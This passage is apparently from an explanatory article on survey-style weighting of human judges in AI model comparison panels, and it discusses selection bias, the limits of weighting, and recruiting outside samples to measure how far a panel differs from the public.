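In the example with 200 older voters, suppose that only a third of older people resemble those on the panel, and that the other two thirds would choose X 35% of the time. The true figure for older people is then 38%, and X's share of the whole population is 45%. The weighted estimate will still be 49.5%, however many people are on the panel. This is another shared bias, but it comes from how the judges came to take part.

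Adding more characteristics to the weights helps if they explain both who joins and what people prefer. Petrova and colleagues mention gender, education and socioeconomic status as candidates for later versions. Familiarity with chatbots would be an obvious addition, but a census doesn't record it, so organizers would need a good separate survey to estimate the population shares. Weighting can't account for people who never go online, since an online panel includes none of them. It also can't be used on a site with anonymous visitors, because their characteristics are unknown.

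Weighting judges' votes to match the public does not make the judges more accurate. Even with perfect weights, a vote on whether a dose is safe would only estimate what the public believes about the dose. Weighting also can't make up for missing evidence. HUMAINE participants declared a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, compared with 10% when asked which was better overall, and most chats had probably given them nothing to judge safety by.

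To find out how far a panel differs from the public, organizers need votes from people outside it. They could write to a random sample of home addresses, lend a tablet to anyone who needs one, and have these people judge the same pairs as the panel. Detecting a gap the size of the one in the example, 45% against 35%, would take about 370 independent votes from each group. Many people won't answer the letter, and those who do may again be the ones who like computers.
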